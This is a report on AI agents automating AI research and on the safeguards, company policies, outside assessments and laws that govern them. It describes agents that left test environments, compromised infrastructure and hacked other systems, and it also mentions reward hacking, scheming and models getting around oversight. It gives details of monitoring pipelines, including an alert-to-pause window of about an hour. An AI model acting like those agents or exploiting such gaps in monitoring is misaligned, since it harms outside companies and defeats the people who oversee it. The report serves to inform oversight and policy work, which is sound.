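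### Breaking the work into parts

Another approach is to divide a hard question into parts that people can judge, then combine their judgements into an answer. A reviewer might check whether the code for an experiment is correct, whether the data support the stated result and whether the result is relevant to the next model. The first two checks are much easier than deciding whether the model is safe.

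The last part is still unclear. The experiment may have used a model that researchers deliberately trained to misbehave, and nobody knows how closely such a model resembles one that became misaligned on its own. Dividing the work is useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but whether this is true of most safety research is an open question.

Combining the answers may be even harder. In the calculation above, a reviewer could correctly judge that each study misses scheming half the time and still underestimate the risk by a factor of 100. Engineers who assess the safety of complex systems sometimes draw networks showing which pieces of evidence depend on one another. Bowkis and colleagues suggest adapting such methods, but a network can only include connections that somebody has thought of.

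### Training on easier tasks

Developers could also train agents on tasks that people can score and hope the skill carries over. For instance, they might train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, then ask it to design a test that reveals whether a new model is honest. Both tasks require understanding why models behave as they do.

It is hard to confirm that the skill has carried over. If people could reliably score the new test, they could have trained the agent on that task directly. An agent that perfectly predicts the results of existing tests may also have learned their flaws, so this training can't be better than the tests.

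Some researchers expect that reinforcement learning on more and more kinds of checkable problems will give models good judgement in general. They can point to models' skill at fuzzy tasks such as writing. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people can usually recognise good writing, so developers could train models directly to write well. Skill at writing is therefore weak evidence of how models will do on tasks that people judge badly.

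### Testing the remedies

Researchers can test these methods on questions that some people can answer and others can't. For example, a physicist might know that a physics argument is wrong while a biologist finds it convincing. If debate helps biologists reach the right answer, that is evidence that it helps non-experts judge arguments. Another test would use research finished after a model's training cutoff, so that the researchers know how it turned out but the outcome isn't in the model's training data.

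Bowkis and colleagues also propose a contest in which one team uses an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers and another team uses its own agents to try to find them. This would measure what reviewers miss, which can't be measured in ordinary use because nobody knows about the errors they overlook.

Another idea is to give people less to read. An agent would replace a large body of research with a few new studies meant to capture its findings. Researchers would score the new studies by how well a second agent could use them to predict the conclusions of the originals. People could then examine a handful of studies closely instead of skimming thousands. But if the originals share an error, new studies that repeat it could score well, because the error would help the second agent predict the originals' conclusions.

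## What safeguards and rules apply to research agents?

Most rules for research agents are voluntary. AI companies write them, judge their own compliance and can change them. Some governments have passed binding laws, but these apply less clearly to an agent used only inside the company that built it than to a product on sale.

### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out how the company intends to manage catastrophic risks. It includes a threshold for automated AI research, which Anthropic considers met in either of two cases:

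- Its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers, at a cost within a factor of five.
- AI progress has become twice as fast, or Anthropic expects it to, plausibly in large part because AI is automating research. The trend must also seem likely to accelerate further.

"Twice as fast" means as much progress in one year as there would otherwise be in two. If more computing power and better algorithms normally multiply the effective scale of training by 9 each year, they would multiply it by 81 (9 × 9) at the doubled rate. Doubling researchers' productivity might not double the rate of progress, because twice the input does not always produce twice the progress.

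Anthropic has found the threshold hard to define and to test. In February 2026, it said it was getting harder to rule out that a model had crossed an earlier version of the threshold. It clarified the definition in April and revised it in July. Under the July version, the second case does not apply if AI only makes up for a slowdown from other causes. For example, if a chip shortage halved the pace of progress and research agents brought it back to normal, Anthropic would depend heavily on its agents but would not have crossed the threshold, unless the agents could also replace its staff.

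### A threshold met by forecast

Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 did not cross the threshold. In November 2026 it reached the same conclusion about Claude Mythos 5.2, though with some uncertainty. A day later, in a filing for its stock market listing, it said it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research.

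Anthropic's progress was already close to the threshold. In August, it said publicly that AI had sped up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version of the same report, it called a factor above two plausible, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR, which read the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

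METR also made its own estimate in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), progress on a benchmark index was 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. These estimates are uncertain enough that careful analysts could disagree, using the same data, about whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

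A forecast lets safeguards start before the acceleration does. Anthropic told investors that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only after it had happened. But outsiders can't check the forecast, because Anthropic has not said which future models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects, and it did not let METR publish the forecasts it was shown.

### What crossing the threshold requires

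Crossing the threshold does not require Anthropic to stop. The company plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for security threats and for worrying behaviour by employees or AI systems. It also plans to do ambitious security research, test its models' alignment systematically, and publish risk reports that at least one outside expert reviews.

The policy has a second, stricter list of recommendations for the whole industry. For example, a developer should make a strong argument that even its chief executive could not misuse its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following this list unilaterally. It does promise to delay development if necessary when it has either clear evidence that no competitor will soon have an equally capable model, or strong evidence that every competitor that will soon have one has contained the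 risk. Neither promise applies if a less careful competitor is close behind, although Anthropic says it might still pause.

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) was firmer. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped that approach in February 2026.

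The policy requires Anthropic's risk reports to cover any internal model that the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If the company finds that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those already analysed, it has 30 days to publish an analysis, so the agents could work for weeks before outsiders learn of the risk. The chief executive and a designated safety officer decide whether the assessment is adequate. The board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it if Anthropic's case depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway.

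As of 12 November, Anthropic was still evaluating what its announcement meant in practice, according to Zinner. Anthropic still listed the July version of the policy as current on 2 December.

### Thresholds at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks AI self-improvement as a category of risk, with High and Critical thresholds. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also has thresholds for AI that speeds up or automates AI research.

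| Company | Threshold | What the company says it will do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its models could replace its research staff, or progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation | Improve security, logging and alignment tests, and publish risk reports |
| OpenAI (High) | The model helps as much as giving every researcher an excellent mid-career engineer as an assistant would have in 2024 | Meet a higher security standard |
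| OpenAI (Critical) | AI research is fully automated, for example if a generation of progress takes a fifth as long as in 2024 for several months | Halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | AI makes progress substantially faster than in the past, or can do the work of any Google team that improves AI at a comparable cost | Review the case for safety before large-scale internal use |

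OpenAI's Critical threshold has the strongest consequence, but it applies only once the company would already have much less time to test each generation of models.

In practice, OpenAI's strictest controls on research agents came from its cybersecurity category. On 7 August 2026, it found preliminary evidence that GPT-6 Astra could reach the Critical level for hacking and moved work on the model to more secure research environments. When OpenAI released Astra on 3 September with stronger protections against harmful hacking, its *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating.

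### OpenAI's pause

On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service that runs code during training. The two-week pause in reinforcement learning, mentioned earlier, covered the newest models OpenAI planned to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the company stopped frontier models in its research clusters from doing any work that could run code or use tools with internet access. It then decided case by case which work could resume.

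Some restrictions lasted longer. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a significant number of research projects involving Astra or hacking were still waiting for stronger security. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the secure environments first.

OpenAI reports that when it restricted work on Astra, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the reinforcement learning work it analysed. It says a 17.2% rise for other models offset about 85% of that fall. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the computing power in that work, and that the total fell by only about 2%.

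The finding covers one week at one company, and the work on other models may have been less useful or less risky. Still, it suggests that a rule meant to slow research overall would have to cover those models too or limit total computing power.

### The controls that followed

OpenAI now requires stronger sandboxes for programs that its models write. It has redesigned its networks so that one compromised program should not be enough to reach the internet. It also requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or an evaluation. For Astra, the requirement covers all tool use.

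In OpenAI's monitoring system, simple detectors check the model's internal activity each time it produces a token and pass possible problems to more capable AI systems, which examine the agent's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting concerning activity. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that nothing is wrong. A dangerous action could therefore continue for about an hour after the system detects it. OpenAI wants the system to eventually shut down such work automatically.

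Monitoring models adds roughly 20% to the computing power used to run them. With a fixed number of chips, a company that monitored everything would run about a sixth fewer agents. That is a substantial reduction, but small compared with the rise in agent use at OpenAI during 2026.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes a similar combination of safeguards. Automated monitors review internal agents' activity after it happens, while sandboxes, code reviews and classifiers (programs that recognise certain kinds of activity) can block harmful actions.

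### Limits on outside research

Anthropic has also restricted how much its public models help others build advanced AI. When it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it made the model less effective at tasks such as building systems for training large language models. Anthropic said it did this because recent models could speed up their own development. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) pointed out that users would not be told.

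Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* accepted Anthropic's right to use openly labelled filters for hacking and biology, but called this part of the safety story damaging. Hidden limits are especially a problem for science, because a researcher could mistake a deliberately weakened answer for the best the model can do. *Behold Mythos!* describes a later form in which Fable 5 either refuses such requests or passes them to a weaker model and tells the user. These limits affect research agents run by Anthropic's customers but do not slow the company's own agents.

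### Outside assessors

Companies have begun to let outside assessors work inside them. METR assessed Anthropic over 11 weeks, using the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's assessors did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models. Anthropic could also remove non-public information from their report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the information could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where it had left out important evidence.

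Anthropic made the arrangement more permanent in October 2026. In *An update on independent evaluators*, it announced that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's, and compared them to examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's reports. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the four organizations to delay publication.

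METR gave the public a less reassuring account than Anthropic's own report had. But unlike bank examiners, who have legal authority, assessors such as METR depend on the company's permission and have no power to stop a training run.

### Agreements to limit the pace

On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each one. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the measure.

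Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. Lower is better. If a model assigns probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ to the *n* tokens that actually come next, its perplexity is:

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures for this measure and offered to collaborate, but argued that it misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also warned that it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

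The last objection is especially important for research agents because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at long projects without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A company could therefore stay within the limit while its agents became far more capable. This kind of training also strengthened reward hacking before the Hugging Face incident. A limit would work better if it were also based on measurements of what agents can do, but those measurements are becoming less reliable.

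Support for slowing down extends beyond these two companies' leaders. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, said that warning shots such as the July attack had made agreements between American AI companies more viable, according to NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026).

### Laws and bills

The European Union has the strongest powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that left test environments and hacked other systems.

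These cases may show whether the law covers internal research. The EU's AI Act excludes research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. Some lawyers argue that the Act therefore doesn't cover the companies' tests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). But the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, so the Commission could argue that it no longer applies when an agent attacks a real company. The lawyers' reading would leave a large gap in the Act, because OpenAI never intended to release the model behind most of the July attack.

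California's SB 53 addresses internal use more directly by requiring large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. But each company still writes its own plan. According to GovAI, companies' voluntary frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act.

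The US federal government relies on voluntary commitments. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed under a White House accord to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, so it is too early to say what the accord has changed.

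Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three major proposals before Congress. All three would create a regulator that could block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Main difference | Effect on research agents |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Sets no binding federal safety standards | Would depend mostly on evaluations and the power to block models |
| MONITOR Act | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model | Approval could come after months of internal use |
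| SAFE AI Act | Puts government evaluators inside companies and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow | Could reach internal agents and self-improvement directly |

The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm other people. Most of its measures wouldn't take effect for 18 months, which is a long time at the current pace of AI research. Lorica points out that any limit on self-improvement would also need a legal definition of it. Anthropic's repeated revisions suggest that legislators will find it difficult to write one. OpenAI supports a more modest rule requiring companies to report publicly on their progress towards recursive self-improvement.

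### Too weak or too costly?

Many critics think companies have left themselves too much freedom. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, published on thezvi, Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's rewrite of the policy broke promises that people had relied on when making important decisions. Coxon accuses Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reports that Max Tegmark, chair of the Future of Life Institute, has criticised Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build itself.

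OpenAI's pause is evidence that a company will sometimes give up research time for safety when no law requires it. However, the pause came after agents had broken into another company, and OpenAI decided for itself when to resume.

The companies emphasise the drawbacks of safeguards. OpenAI says its new security measures caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones could no longer do safety research on the best models. This is a reasonable objection to a long pause by one company, but a weaker one to monitoring, which disrupts research far less than a pause.

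It also supports rules that bind every developer. Anthropic accepts this and says the best solution is probably for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether that case is good enough.
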